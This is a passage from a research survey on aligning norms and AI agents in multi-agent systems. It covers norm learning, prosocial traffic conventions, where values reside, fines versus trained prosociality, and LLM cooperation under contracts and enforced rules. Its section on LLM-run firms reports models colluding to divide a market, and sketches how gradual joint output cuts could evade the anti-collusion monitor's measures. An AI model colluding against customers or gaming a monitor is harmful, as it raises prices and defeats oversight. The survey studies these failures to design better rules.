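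Some of the imaginary norms were harmless, such as an obligation to clean the river at 40% pollution, which follows from the real one. Others were accidental. Regular cleaning kept the river from getting more than 55% polluted, so the learner concluded that nobody may move when it is that dirty. The learner also tended to miss the farmer's obligation to pay the cleaner, because the farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay and often failed. An agent like this could serve its owner badly by obeying rules that don't exist, although it learns far faster than methods that need millions of steps of trial and error.

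In another experiment, newcomers replaced agents at the end of their lifespans. The prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the group's obligations disappeared even when agents lived for 600. One possible reason is that these agents drew a new set of norms to obey every ten steps, so a cleaner could abandon the river halfway through the job. Three learners that started without any norms also converged on shared rules, many of them useless. The designer had penalized these agents for breaking any norm they believed in, whatever its effects. Such agents need a way to judge norms, like the one Montes and colleagues propose, or they may maintain a harmful rule as readily as a useful one.

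These experiments included no punishment. Sanctions would give agents another reason to comply. They would also be evidence that a norm exists, because they show that others object to an action rather than merely avoid it. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) emphasises this effect on onlookers. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a punishment is a number that affects only the agent receiving it, whereas everyone who sees or hears about a public sanction learns from it.

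*NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether language models can use this evidence. A newcomer to a simulated community of six to ten agents has a task, such as ordering at a café counter and then leaving. The community has a hidden norm, and a red X marks anybody who breaks it. The norms are arbitrary, such as queueing in a zigzag, so that a model can't recall them from its training. After 200 steps, the newcomer has to apply what it has learned to new situations where the shortest route would break the norm.

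The best model completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of the tests. Models sometimes changed their behaviour after being sanctioned, but they learned little from other agents' conduct or sanctions. Fine-tuning helped somewhat, though it barely improved their ability to learn from others. The Bayesian learner started with a list that contained the right answers, while the language models had to think of the norm themselves, so the results aren't directly comparable, even if the Bayesian learner looks better.

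If agents learn norms only from the sanctions they receive themselves, each newcomer may have to break a norm to learn it. In a marketplace with a million agents, that could mean a million violations of a single norm. A platform can avoid this by publishing its rules, but that doesn't help with expectations that nobody has written down.

### Giving way to those who have waited longest

Agents can also adjust their behaviour towards each other while shared rules are still forming. In *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (2020), Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues simulated cars at a crossroads. When two cars are about to enter the same square, each can go or stop. The cars learn which works better and pass their experience on to later cars travelling in the same direction. The resulting rules are conventions, although Mashayekhi and colleagues call them norms.

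With 30% more traffic on the north-south road, the east-west cars learned to stop in about 25,000 steps. When the experimenters reversed the traffic imbalance, the cars reversed the convention in only about 6,000 steps.

Such a convention is efficient, but it can keep a car on the quieter road waiting for a long time. Mashayekhi and colleagues therefore gave the cars a term they call guilt. When car *i* has the right of way over car *j*, its guilt is

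−β × max(*f*ⱼ − *f*ᵢ − *c*, 0)

where *f* is the cost of each car's waiting so far, *c* is the inequality that a car tolerates, and β is its sensitivity to guilt. In the experiment, β was 0.5, *c* was 4, and waiting *d* steps cost *d*^1.1, up to a maximum of 6. If car *i* has not waited at all and car *j* has waited three steps, the difference in cost is 3.3 and there is no guilt. After five steps the difference is 5.9, so car *i* subtracts 0.94 from its estimate of how good it is to go. Repeated encounters lower this estimate until the car learns to give way.

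Guilt reduced the number of cars that waited six steps, the longest delay, from 650 to 425. Of the 225 cars that no longer waited six steps, 200 waited four and 25 waited five. Mashayekhi and colleagues relate this to the philosopher John Rawls's principle of improving the position of whoever is worst off. But the longest delay was still six steps, and 99% of cars waited at most three with or without guilt, so the benefit was small. The framework as a whole had a larger benefit, cutting mean travel time by 18.55% compared with traffic signals that respond to arriving cars.

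The cars also need to know how long others have waited. If they relied on each other's reports, a selfish car could exaggerate its wait to get through sooner.

### Aligning institutions as well as AI systems

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, apply the case for joint adjustment to companies, markets and governments. An AI system that does exactly what its operator wants can still cause harm if the operator's goals conflict with those of other people. In their main example, a user wants meaningful connection, the recommender system measures engagement, the company counts daily active users, and the market tracks quarterly revenue. A better recommender would not solve this problem if the company still had to maximise engagement. They therefore want to align AI systems and institutions at the same time.

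They trace part of the problem to the way designers represent values. Preferences record what people choose but not why, so compulsive scrolling looks the same as genuine interest. Written principles can be interpreted in conflicting ways. If a student asks an assistant for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to be helpful could justify giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the material. When a system that follows written principles does something harmful, it is hard to tell which principle it misread. Adding "be safe" could then make it refuse to give any medical advice.

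Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which specify what can count as a value and how values relate to each other, but leave people free to disagree about which values to hold. Klingefjord and colleagues have already developed one, called Moral Graph Elicitation. A language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Someone who starts with a Bible verse may end up caring about whether the girl can talk to mentors she trusts. Participants then judge which of two values is wiser to follow in that situation, and an algorithm combines their judgements into a graph to find the wisest values.

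In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is good evidence that people would accept the procedure, but not that a model trained on the results would act on those values. The institutional half is much less developed. One idea is an intermediary that bargains for thousands of users and pays AI companies according to how much they improve those users' lives. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations.

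These models are also not fully neutral, because deciding what can count as a value settles some disagreements before anyone is interviewed. One version excludes aims that are only a means to something else, such as acquiring wealth, whereas Schwartz's basic values include power over resources.

### When both parts move

The main objection to adjusting norms and agents together is that it makes failures harder to trace. Suppose complaints about hidden defects double in a month when a marketplace relaxed its disclosure rule and several firms updated their shopping agents. The rule, the updates or the combination could be responsible. In a simulation, a designer could test each version of the rule with each version of the agents, which takes four runs. Testing every combination of ten rule changes and ten updates would take about a million. In a real market, the operator sees only the combination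 that happened.

The adjustments can also interfere with each other. Say a marketplace gives buyers 10 days to return a phone, while the agents' owners think 30 days would be right. If each side adopts the other's position, the rule becomes 30 days and the owners favour 10, so they are as far apart as before. If each moves halfway, they meet at 20 days. But if the owners cover 90% of the gap and the marketplace only 10%, they meet at 12. A misalignment index would be zero in both cases, even though the outcome depended on who moved faster, not on which return period was better. Ajmeri and colleagues recognise the danger of runaway feedback and call for research on how fast norms and values can safely change, but they don't specify what should determine the result.

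One remedy is to adjust norms and values in turn rather than both freely at once. Mashayekhi and colleagues activated guilt in their simulation only at step 40,000, after the conventions had settled, because otherwise the system might never stabilise.

Holding one part still has its own cost, as Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, show with a mathematical model. Each person has an assistant that keeps a model of their values. As society changes, people's values adapt, but the assistant pulls them back towards its model, which reflects their past values. Leaving out random changes and the influence of neighbours, their equations imply that people's values trail steadily changing conditions by

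(*v*/*w*) × (1 + α/λ)

where *v* is the speed at which conditions change, *w* is the rate at which people adapt, α is the strength of the assistant's pull, and λ is the rate at which it updates its model. If conditions shift by 1 point a month and people close a tenth of the gap each month, they trail by 10 points without an assistant. With a pull of 0.2 and an update rate of 0.02, they trail by 110 points. Raising the update rate to 0.2 reduces this to 20. The model assumes that fitting in with current conditions is useful, which is doubtful when the conditions are bad, and the numbers here are only illustrative. Still, it suggests that freezing an assistant's picture of its user to make failures easier to trace could hold the user back.

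Taking turns also requires control over both the norms and the agents' values. Amazon could freeze its rules for a month, but Meta could still update Muse in the meantime.

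## Where each approach locates values

Montes and Sierra report an alignment of 0.95 with equality for a set of tax rules. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues apply the word "ethical" to the policies that individual agents learn in an apple-gathering task. Noriega and Plaza, who study how to govern systems that people share with software agents, assume that designers can put values into the agents' decision-making or into the mechanisms that coordinate everybody's behaviour. A third possibility is that values belong to the people who judge the outcomes, and that rules and agents can only serve those people well or badly. Where values are located affects what a designer has to measure and what needs fixing when something goes wrong.

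### Norms, agents and judges

Montes and Sierra treat alignment as a property of norms. A tax rate, for example, is aligned with equality if it helps bring about outcomes that score well on equality. The agents never have to interpret the value, so the designer alone decides what it means.

Learning-based alignment puts the value into the agent. The value's meaning comes from whoever writes the reward or, in value-system learning, from the people whose choices the program learns from. Montes and colleagues also want values inside the agent, but they object that earlier work only attached values as labels to certain actions or states. They argue that values should be part of how the agent reasons. For example, an agent might have the label "honest" attached to mentioning a scratch and still be unable to work out whether to mention a weak battery.

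*Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) represents a value as a preference over states of the world and combines the preferences of a group, such as the people a system affects. A norm is aligned with the value if it leads to states that the group prefers. For example, if a marketplace gives buyers longer to return a phone, the buyers' rating of the market, on a scale from -1 to 1, might rise from 0.2 to 0.8 while the sellers' falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The average rises from 0.35 to 0.45, so the rule looks aligned. But if only the less satisfied group's rating counts, the score falls from the buyers' 0.2 to the sellers' 0.1, and the same rule looks misaligned. Whoever decides how to combine the ratings therefore helps determine what the value means.

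| Where the value resides | Access required | Who fixes its meaning | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the norms | Control of the rules and a model of how agents respond | The system's designer | The norms lead to outcomes that score badly, even if every agent obeys |
| In the agent | Control of each agent's design or training | The author of the reward, or the people the agent learns from | The agent acts against the value, even if no harm results |
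| In the people who judge | Knowledge of what people prefer | Those people, and whoever combines their preferences | People prefer the world without the norm or the agent |

Judging one event by the standards in the last column can lead to conflicting verdicts. If a seller's agent hides a crack in a phone from a buyer who only wants it for spare parts, the agent has acted dishonestly, but the buyer may not mind. If the fees drive small sellers out even when every agent obeys the rules, the rules have failed, but no agent has done anything wrong.

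The three locations partly depend on each other. A value semantics function stands in for somebody's judgement of the outcome, and it can be a poor substitute. In the tax society, the equality norms raised the fairness score, though it stayed negative. However, in the run that Montes and Sierra plot, most evaders became the richest agents. The function does not account for how rich those evaders are, so somebody has to look at the outcome to judge whether it is fair. This is a good reason to treat people's judgement as the final test, even for a designer who can only adjust rules.

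### Whether content or consequences make a norm support a value

Researchers who agree that alignment is a property of norms disagree about what makes a norm aligned. Montes and Sierra call themselves consequentialists, meaning that a designer has to look at a norm's outcomes to find out whether it supports a value. They read Serramia and colleagues as implicitly deontological, which here means that a norm supports a value because of what it requires or allows, regardless of its outcomes.

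In the airport example by Serramia and colleagues, the decision maker states that permission to cross freely promotes free movement, while duties to show a passport or pass a security check promote safety. Montes and Sierra object that the group's calculations use this kind of input without further justification.

The deontological label is debatable, since a decision maker could consult crime statistics before stating that security checks promote safety. But one of the method's consistency rules supports Montes and Sierra's reading. Under this rule, two norms that exclude each other cannot be recorded as promoting the same value. "Drive on the left" and "drive on the right" would each make the roads safer if everybody followed it, yet the designer would have to register them as substitutes rather than record both as promoting safety. The rule makes sense if a norm supports a value through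 its content, because opposite demands then seem to serve opposite ends, but it makes little sense if only consequences count.

Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023) provide the missing justification in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, and they base it on the content of norms. Drawing on the ethics literature, they argue that whether a norm promotes a value depends on how the norm regulates an action and how the value judges that action. If an action is good to perform and bad to skip, an obligation to perform it promotes the value and a prohibition demotes it. This reasoning underlies the formula for scoring norms from ratings of praiseworthiness, and it doesn't involve predicting how agents will respond.

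In their running example, the garbage game described earlier, one candidate norm obliges agents to clean up garbage that blocks their path. If cleaning up rates 0.8 for civility and failing to do so rates −0.6, the obligation scores (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7.

Suppose that 100 agents cross a littered square every day and that, without any norm, ten of them each pick up one piece of garbage. The norm applies only to agents that find garbage in front of them, so agents in a hurry start walking around the square. If 95 do this and the other five each remove one piece, the norm halves the amount of garbage collected. Judged by its content, the norm still strongly promotes civility, even though its effect is to make the square dirtier.

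Similarly, the equality norms in the tax society detect and fine evaders, yet they score −0.28 on fairness, which here means punishing evaders. However, the society scored −0.59 before it had any norms. Montes and Sierra also define relative alignment, the difference between the scores of two normative systems, and on this measure the equality norms improve fairness by 0.31. A consequentialist therefore has to specify whether a norm "supports" a value when it leads to a good outcome or when it improves on the alternative.

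Some cases also favour judging norms by content. One example is a rule that allows a marketplace to read buyers' private messages. If the state of the system records only money and goods, the rule has no effect on the score. The designer could add messages to the state, and then the rule would score badly on privacy once the marketplace read something. But if the marketplace never uses its permission, the only remaining objection is to the rule's content. A consequentialist might reply that buyers who know about the rule will write less freely, which is also a consequence, and that a permission with no effect on anybody is harmless. People who value privacy as a right are unlikely to accept this reply.

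Judging a norm by its consequences is the safer test for an operator who does not control the agents, because the operator cannot dictate how they respond. But the test is only as good as the operator's prediction of that response. In the square example, the norm would also have passed in a simulation whose agents never change their route.

### Two solutions to one prisoner's dilemma

A norm and a trained disposition can produce the same behaviour but respond differently when circumstances change. The Prisoner's Dilemma given earlier shows how. Two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0.

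As before, an expected fine above 1 makes a selfish agent cooperate. Suppose the fine is 4 and the platform detects half of all defections, so the expected fine is 2. Against a cooperator, the agent gets 2 for cooperating and 3 − 2 = 1 for defecting. Against a defector, it gets 0 for cooperating and 1 − 2 = −1 for defecting.

The designer could instead abolish the fine and train the agents to maximise their own payoff plus α times the total payoff of both players:

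- Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 2 + 4α and defecting is worth 3 + 3α.
- Against a defector, cooperating is worth 0 + 3α and defecting is worth 1 + 2α.

In both cases the agent cooperates if α is above 1. This matches the earlier result that a prosocial agent has to give the other player's payoff more than half the weight of its own. Because the total includes the agent's own payoff, that payoff has a weight of 1 + α and the other player's has a weight of α, and α/(1 + α) is more than a half when α is above 1.

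Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, study this threshold in general. They define a game's selfishness level as the smallest fraction of total welfare that each player must receive, on top of its own payoff, for some outcome with the highest possible welfare to be a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. For a Prisoner's Dilemma with *n* players, where cooperating costs *c* and gives *b* to each of the others, the level is

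*c* / (*b*(*n* − 1) − *c*)

Here *b* is 2, *c* is 1 and *n* is 2, so the level is 1. At exactly 1 the agents are indifferent, and anything higher makes cooperation strictly better. With ten players the level is only 1/17, because each cooperator benefits nine others.

Other games require more concern for others, sometimes more than any agent could have. In a public goods game where the pool grows by half, the level is 1 for three players and 1.97 for 100. For the Tragedy of the Commons it is infinite, so no finite weight on total welfare is enough. Whether an agent is prosocial enough therefore depends on the game, much as the necessary ethical weight depended on the largest temptation the agent would face.

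Suppose the designer sets α to 1.5. The table gives the average payoffs of two players after any fines, first when the platform detects fewer defections and then when a selfish newcomer replaces one of the agents. In the last column, the designer has trained the agents and kept the fine.

| Situation | Selfish agents, fine of 4 | Trained agents, no fine | Trained agents, fine of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
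| 50% detection | 2 each | 2 each | 2 each |
| 20% detection | 0.2 each | 2 each | 2 each |
| 50% detection, selfish newcomer | 2 each | Newcomer 3, other 0 | 2 each |
| 20% detection, selfish newcomer | 0.2 each | Newcomer 3, other 0 | Newcomer 2.2, other 0 |

When detection falls to 20%, the expected fine drops to 0.8 and the selfish agents defect. They end up with 0.2 each, less than the 1 they would get without fines, because the platform keeps the money. The platform would have to raise the fine above 5 to restore cooperation at this detection rate. The trained agents keep cooperating because they weren't doing so to avoid fines.

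A newcomer causes the opposite problem. The fine gives it the same reason to cooperate as it gives everyone else, so a platform with good detection hardly needs to know who has joined. Without the fine, the newcomer defects, and its trained partner keeps cooperating because their combined payoff is then 3, compared with 2 if both defect. If ten trained agents each play every other agent once, each gets 18. If a selfish newcomer replaces one of them, it gets 27 and the others get 16 each, so the newcomer's owner has a good reason not to train it.

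Using both methods fails only when detection is poor and a selfish agent is present. Even then, the platform would lose cooperation only in games that involve a selfish agent, whereas with fines alone it would lose it in every game.

The example also suggests that alignment depends on both the norms and the agents. When the newcomer enters the market without fines, the rules and the trained agent's policy stay the same, but the total payoff falls from 4 to 3. An alignment score therefore applies to the norms in a given population, and an operator can't assume it will stay the same when the participants change. A designer who locates the value in the agent could say that the trained agent behaved perfectly, but its owner got nothing and may well disagree.

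### When a trained agent's behaviour counts as moral

At 50% detection, an observer who sees only cooperation cannot tell the trained agents from the selfish ones. Whether both are behaving morally depends on what "morally" means for a machine. Knoks and Slavkovik try to clarify this with ideas from metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies concepts such as right, good and reason, which apply to law and self-interest as well as morality. An action can be prudent but morally wrong, so judging whether an agent behaves morally requires a standard other than the agent's own interest.

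In reinforcement learning, the ordinary reward can represent the agent's self-interest, and the policy that maximises it is the prudent one. Knoks and Slavkovik argue that morality needs a separate reward function. Behaviour then counts as moral if the policy behind it is morally good, right or fitting according to that function. A single action can look bad in isolation and still be right because it belongs to the best policy.

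Knoks and Slavkovik apply this to three projects. In one, Noothigattu and colleagues taught an agent to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. The agent switched between a policy that maximised its score and one learned from demonstrations of the desired behaviour. But the reward inferred from the demonstrations mixed the game's ordinary aims with the penalty for eating ghosts. Since there was no separate moral reward, Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that there is no principled basis for calling any of the agent's behaviour moral or immoral.

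Abel and colleagues used a separate ethical reward. Their agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill three of them, but it can ask before acting. The best policy is to ask and then do whatever the answer recommends. This satisfies the demand for a moral standard, but in one of the two cases the morally best action is to kill three people. Knoks and Slavkovik call this moral theory very odd. They also object that the agent's policy is moral only incidentally, because the agent learned it by maximising expected reward.

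Recent work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues fits the criteria better, because it uses a separate reward for each value, which allows for several kinds of moral consideration. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the ranking of the values never changes, although their importance can depend on the situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in another situation a promise might outweigh somebody's welfare. They also object that one of the supposedly ethical values is the agent's own achievement. It never ranks first, but it can rank above another value, in which case the agent will sometimes choose success over morality.

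In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the total payoff could serve as the moral reward. Cooperating maximises it, so both the trained agent and the selfish agent that fears a fine do the morally right thing. They differ in what Knoks and Slavkovik call fittingness, which is whether an agent responds to a situation in the right way. Donating to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying is fitting, while donating because most doctors have brown eyes is not, even though the money does the same good. The selfish agent cooperates because of the fine, which has nothing to do with anybody's welfare. This difference matters in practice because it predicts which agent will defect when detection fails.

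Knoks and Slavkovik contrast their view with research on normative multi-agent systems, where an agent's behaviour is moral if it complies with norms that somebody has stipulated to be moral. That test is easy to apply, but an agent that exploits others in a way no norm forbids will pass it. The same agent can fail Knoks and Slavkovik's test, provided the moral reward covers that kind of exploitation.

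As the cake example shows, Knoks and Slavkovik's criteria do not establish whether the "moral" reward is in fact moral. People have to judge that, just as they have to judge a value semantics function. Knoks and Slavkovik suggest only that, other things being equal, an approach is more promising the better it fits the criteria, and they do not intend the criteria to be decisive.

### Testing where a property resides

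An absence of violations does not show whether the agents or the rules prevented them. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports two set-ups with no violations in 384 runs each, one because the agents attempted none and the other because the system blocked every attempt. Researchers can distinguish such cases by varying the agents and the rules in separate experiments, keeping the other fixed each time.

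*Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) describes a simulated mining settlement whose inhabitants draw water, dig ore and haul it away. A ledger checks each attempted action against the actual state of the world, then either adds it to the official history or refuses it and gives a reason. The experimenters chose in advance five properties the system should have. There should be only one official history, the ledger should refuse every invalid action and give a reason, and the ledger alone should be enough to reconstruct everyone's duties. It should also never accept the same work twice or accept a false claim that a duty is complete.

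In one set of experiments, they kept the ledger's enforcement fixed and changed the inhabitants in four ways:

- They removed the filter that decides which observations become lasting beliefs. The average number of stored beliefs rose from 817 to about 44,000, and the number of accepted acts fell from 16.7 to 5.7 per run.
- They shut inhabitants down in the middle of a task and restarted them. The inhabitants recovered their duties from the ledger and did not repeat any accepted work.
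- They replaced the original inhabitants, which were hand-built programs, with a language model. It made 2,581 claims to have completed a duty, all of them true. When another inhabitant had reserved something it wanted, it tried at most three times per run and gave up, while the original programs tried about 40 times.
- They told the inhabitants a lie about a batch of ore that did not exist. Those that trusted the source made roughly 900 useless attempts per run to act on it, and those that distrusted it made none. The ledger refused all 5,455 of these attempts.

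The five properties held in every run, although the inhabitants' productivity and mistakes varied greatly. This suggests that the properties came from the ledger rather than from whoever was acting. The ledger kept the lie out of the official history, but only the inhabitants' own distrust could prevent the wasted effort.

In the other set, Marsden and colleagues kept the inhabitants fixed and changed the rules of a tribunal that investigates why parts of the mine collapse. Saboteurs weaken the supports at night, and the tribunal has to identify the cause days later. One rule preserves the earlier reading whenever a new warning replaces it, so that the tribunal can recognise a sudden change and examine the site more closely. Adding this rule reduced the number of verdicts that blamed an innocent inhabitant from 44 to 4, out of 107 verdicts on sabotage. Correct verdicts rose from 35 to 75,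 and unexplained cases stayed at 28.

The experimenters also varied whether the tribunal could consult the inhabitants' beliefs, as it normally does. When all physical marks of sabotage were unreadable, a tribunal with access to these beliefs blamed innocents in 60 of 102 verdicts, while a tribunal without access left all 102 cases unexplained. Once the experimenters added an honest eyewitness, the beliefs helped in nine of eleven comparisons. False blame is the closest thing in the study to a moral value, and changes to the rules alone made it common or rare among the same inhabitants.

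One objection is that the ledger refused invalid acts because its designers built it to. Marsden and colleagues reply that engineers also design databases to stay consistent, and that it is still worth testing whether they do so under load. This reply is convincing for the refusals, which thousands of invalid attempts tested, but less so for false claims of completed work. As Marsden and colleagues acknowledge, no inhabitant ever submitted such a claim, so the ledger never had to reject one.

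The five properties also resemble regimented norms, because an invalid act could never enter the official history. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about fines, which work only if agents respond to them. The inhabitants also had no reason to look for a way around the ledger, as a self-interested trading agent might. All the results come from one simulated settlement, and the experimenters never changed the inhabitants and the rules at the same time, so they would have missed a failure that occurs only when both change. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the combination of training and fines worked with poor detection and with a selfish newcomer, and failed only when both occurred together.

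## Whether good rules suffice for self-interested agents

If rules could always make selfish agents cooperate, as fines do in the Prisoner's Dilemma when defection is reliably detected, an operator could accept agents from any firm without asking what they value. Experiments with language models suggest that rules can achieve much of this. But rules can cover only what someone can describe and check, which limits how well they work on selfish agents.

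### Mechanisms that make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues compared several mechanisms on the same models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points. Their four games include the Prisoner's Dilemma and the three-player public goods game described earlier.

In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, both receive the lower one, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. Two players who name 5 get 5 each, but a player who undercuts to 4 gets 6, and the same reasoning leads selfish players to name 2. In the Trust Game, the first player can invest and the second can share the return. Each gets 10 if the first invests and the second shares, but the second can get 20 by keeping everything. A selfish first player therefore doesn't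 invest, and each gets 4.

The researchers added four kinds of mechanism to these games:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate until the other defects, then defect for good. Cooperating brings 2 per round for an expected five rounds, or 10. Defecting at once brings 3, then 1 per round for an expected four rounds, or 7.
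- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but see what the new partner did recently. A richer version also shows how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation.** Players can delegate their choice to a mediator whose plan is public. If the mediator cooperates when both players delegate and defects when only one does, delegating is never worse than choosing for oneself.
- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments that depend on their actions. If each defector owes the other player 1.5, defecting against a cooperator brings 1.5 and cooperating brings 2. Against a defector, cooperating brings 1.5 and defecting brings 1.

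The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model made a proposal, the players voted, and they then played under the winning one.

In theory, all four mechanisms can support full cooperation among selfish players. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't predict what the models will do. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everybody defects and 1 is the payoff when everybody cooperates.

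| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' partners | 0.23 | not measured |
| Reputation, partners only | 0.32 | not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and earned less than the newer models.

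The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more. Without a mechanism, this selection eliminated the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, and made everyone worse off. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection raised cooperation almost to the maximum. In the public goods game with contracts, for example, Qwen earned the second-highest payoff at first but the second-lowest by the end.

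This is good evidence for rules, because one would expect selection for individual payoff to destroy cooperation. However, the simulation selects only among six existing models, so it does not show what would happen if a firm trained an agent to find weaknesses in a contract. Tewolde and colleagues leave purpose-built agents to future work.

The poor results for reputation matter for marketplaces that rely on reviews. The models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no history, and extra information about the partner's partners made things worse. Contracts may have worked better because a single good proposal can solve the problem for everybody. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. In the Trust Game, the figure was only 50% to 67% for most models.

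### Written principles and enforced rules

These games affect only the players. When others are affected too, cooperation between the players can be harmful, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support collusion. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested rules meant to prevent collusion.

In their experiment, language models run two firms that sell the same two products over many rounds. Each firm makes one of the products more cheaply than its rival. The firms choose how much to produce, and higher total output lowers the price. The setting comes from a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, in which language models divided the market between themselves without communicating.

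The parameters of that earlier study show why they would. A unit costs a firm 40 or 50 to make, depending on the product, and each product's price is 100 minus half its total output. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, each firm makes 46.7 units of its cheaper product and 26.7 of the other. Both products sell for 63.3, and each firm earns 1,444. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, it produces 60 units, charges 70 and earns 1,800. Customers then lose 444 on each product, more than the 356 each firm gains.

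Either firm could then earn an extra 200 in a single round by entering the other's market. Selfish firms hold back only because they expect to meet again, so the same repetition that helped the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma hurts the customers here.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the firms maximised profit. In the second, their prompts also contained written principles that forbade collusion. In the third, a program monitored the market and punished signs of collusion, first with a warning, then with fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally with suspension. Firms could earn back their good standing.

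| | No rules | Written principles | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written principles made little difference on average. They reduced the score from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast ran both firms, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. Enforcement reduced the score for all six combinations of models.

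In the example, colluding gains a firm 356 per round, and the lowest fine takes 630 of its 1,800, so the program would have to fine at least 57% of colluding rounds to cancel the gain. A fine of 75% lowers that share to 27%. In the experiment, the threat of a fine did not always stop firms from colluding. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines.

In the companion paper *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on training alone, because a model can learn a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. In a well-known example, an agent trained on game levels with a coin at the right-hand end learned to go right, and ignored the coin when the experimenters moved it. Enforced rules only require the agent to respond to incentives, even if it has the wrong goal.

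Good rules still require the designer to measure the right thing. In the market experiment, the enforcement program penalised firms for concentration (one firm dominating a product) and specialisation (a firm neglecting one of its products). The collusion score uses the same two measures. Suppose both firms cut their competitive output of each product by 18%. The price rises to 70, just as when they divide the market, and each firm earns 1,582 instead of 1,444. But the market shares don't change, so the collusion score is 0. The program also checks for sudden joint moves, which the firms could avoid by cutting output gradually.

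There is no sign that the models did this, but the score could not have shown it if they had. The lower profits don't rule it out either, because fines also reduce profits. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds. A rule that used prices as well as market shares could fix this weakness.

### States that a rule cannot tell apart

Some weaknesses are harder to fix because the designer lacks the information needed to write a better rule. This problem is the basis of the case against relying on rules alone in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026). The paper draws on the economic theory of incomplete contracts, which studies agreements that cannot cover everything that might happen. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had already applied this theory to AI alignment in 2019.

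An invented example, not from either paper, illustrates the problem. An agent at a phone repair shop can replace a phone's battery (action A) or its charging port (action B). Half the phones need A and half need B. The right repair produces a total welfare of 10 and the wrong one 4. The shop privately gains 2 from replacing a battery, whether or not the phone needs one. The platform can see which repair the agent made, but not which one the phone needed.

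A selfish agent always replaces the battery, so the average welfare is (10 + 4)/2 = 7. If the platform subsidizes port replacements by more than 2, the agent always replaces the port, and the average is still 7. Prohibiting either repair has the same result. A rule that depends only on the action can change which phones get the wrong repair, but half of all phones still get one.

Now suppose the agent adds *w* times the total welfare to its private gain. For a phone that needs a new port, replacing the battery is worth 2 + 4*w* to the agent and replacing the port is worth 10*w*, so it correctly replaces the port if *w* is above 1/3. It also replaces batteries that need replacing, so average welfare rises to 10.

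When the two approaches are combined, the agent needs much less concern for others. With a subsidy of 1.9 for port repairs, the agent compares 2 + 4*w* with 1.9 + 10*w*, so *w* only has to exceed 0.1/6, or about 0.02. The subsidy moves money from the platform to the shop and leaves total welfare unchanged. The rule removes most of the temptation, and the agent's values lead it to act on information that the rule cannot use.

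A real platform would not know the temptation so precisely. If the private gain from replacing a battery varied from 1 to 3 between shops, a subsidy of 2 would leave a temptation of at most 1 in either direction. The necessary weight would then be 1/6, compared with 1/2 without the subsidy.

### What the theorem assumes

Huang and colleagues formalise the problem by dividing the possible states of the world into cells. A rule has to treat all states in a cell alike. They call a cell incontractible if no combination of actions is best in all of its states. The two kinds of faulty phone form such a cell.

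They then define the cooperation gap of a mechanism *M* as

Δ(*M*) = E[*W*\*(ω) − *W*ˢᴵ(*M*, ω)]

where ω is the state, *W*\* is the highest possible welfare in that state, and *W*ˢᴵ is the welfare in the best Nash equilibrium of self-interested agents under *M*. The theorem states that the gap is positive for every mechanism, provided that a condition called strict incontractibility holds. Under this condition, whichever mechanism the designer chooses, there are states with a positive probability in which no best outcome is an equilibrium.

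The theorem follows almost directly from its assumption. In those states, even the best equilibrium yields less than the highest welfare, and in the others it can at most equal it, so it yields less on average. How much the theorem matters in practice depends on how often the assumption holds.

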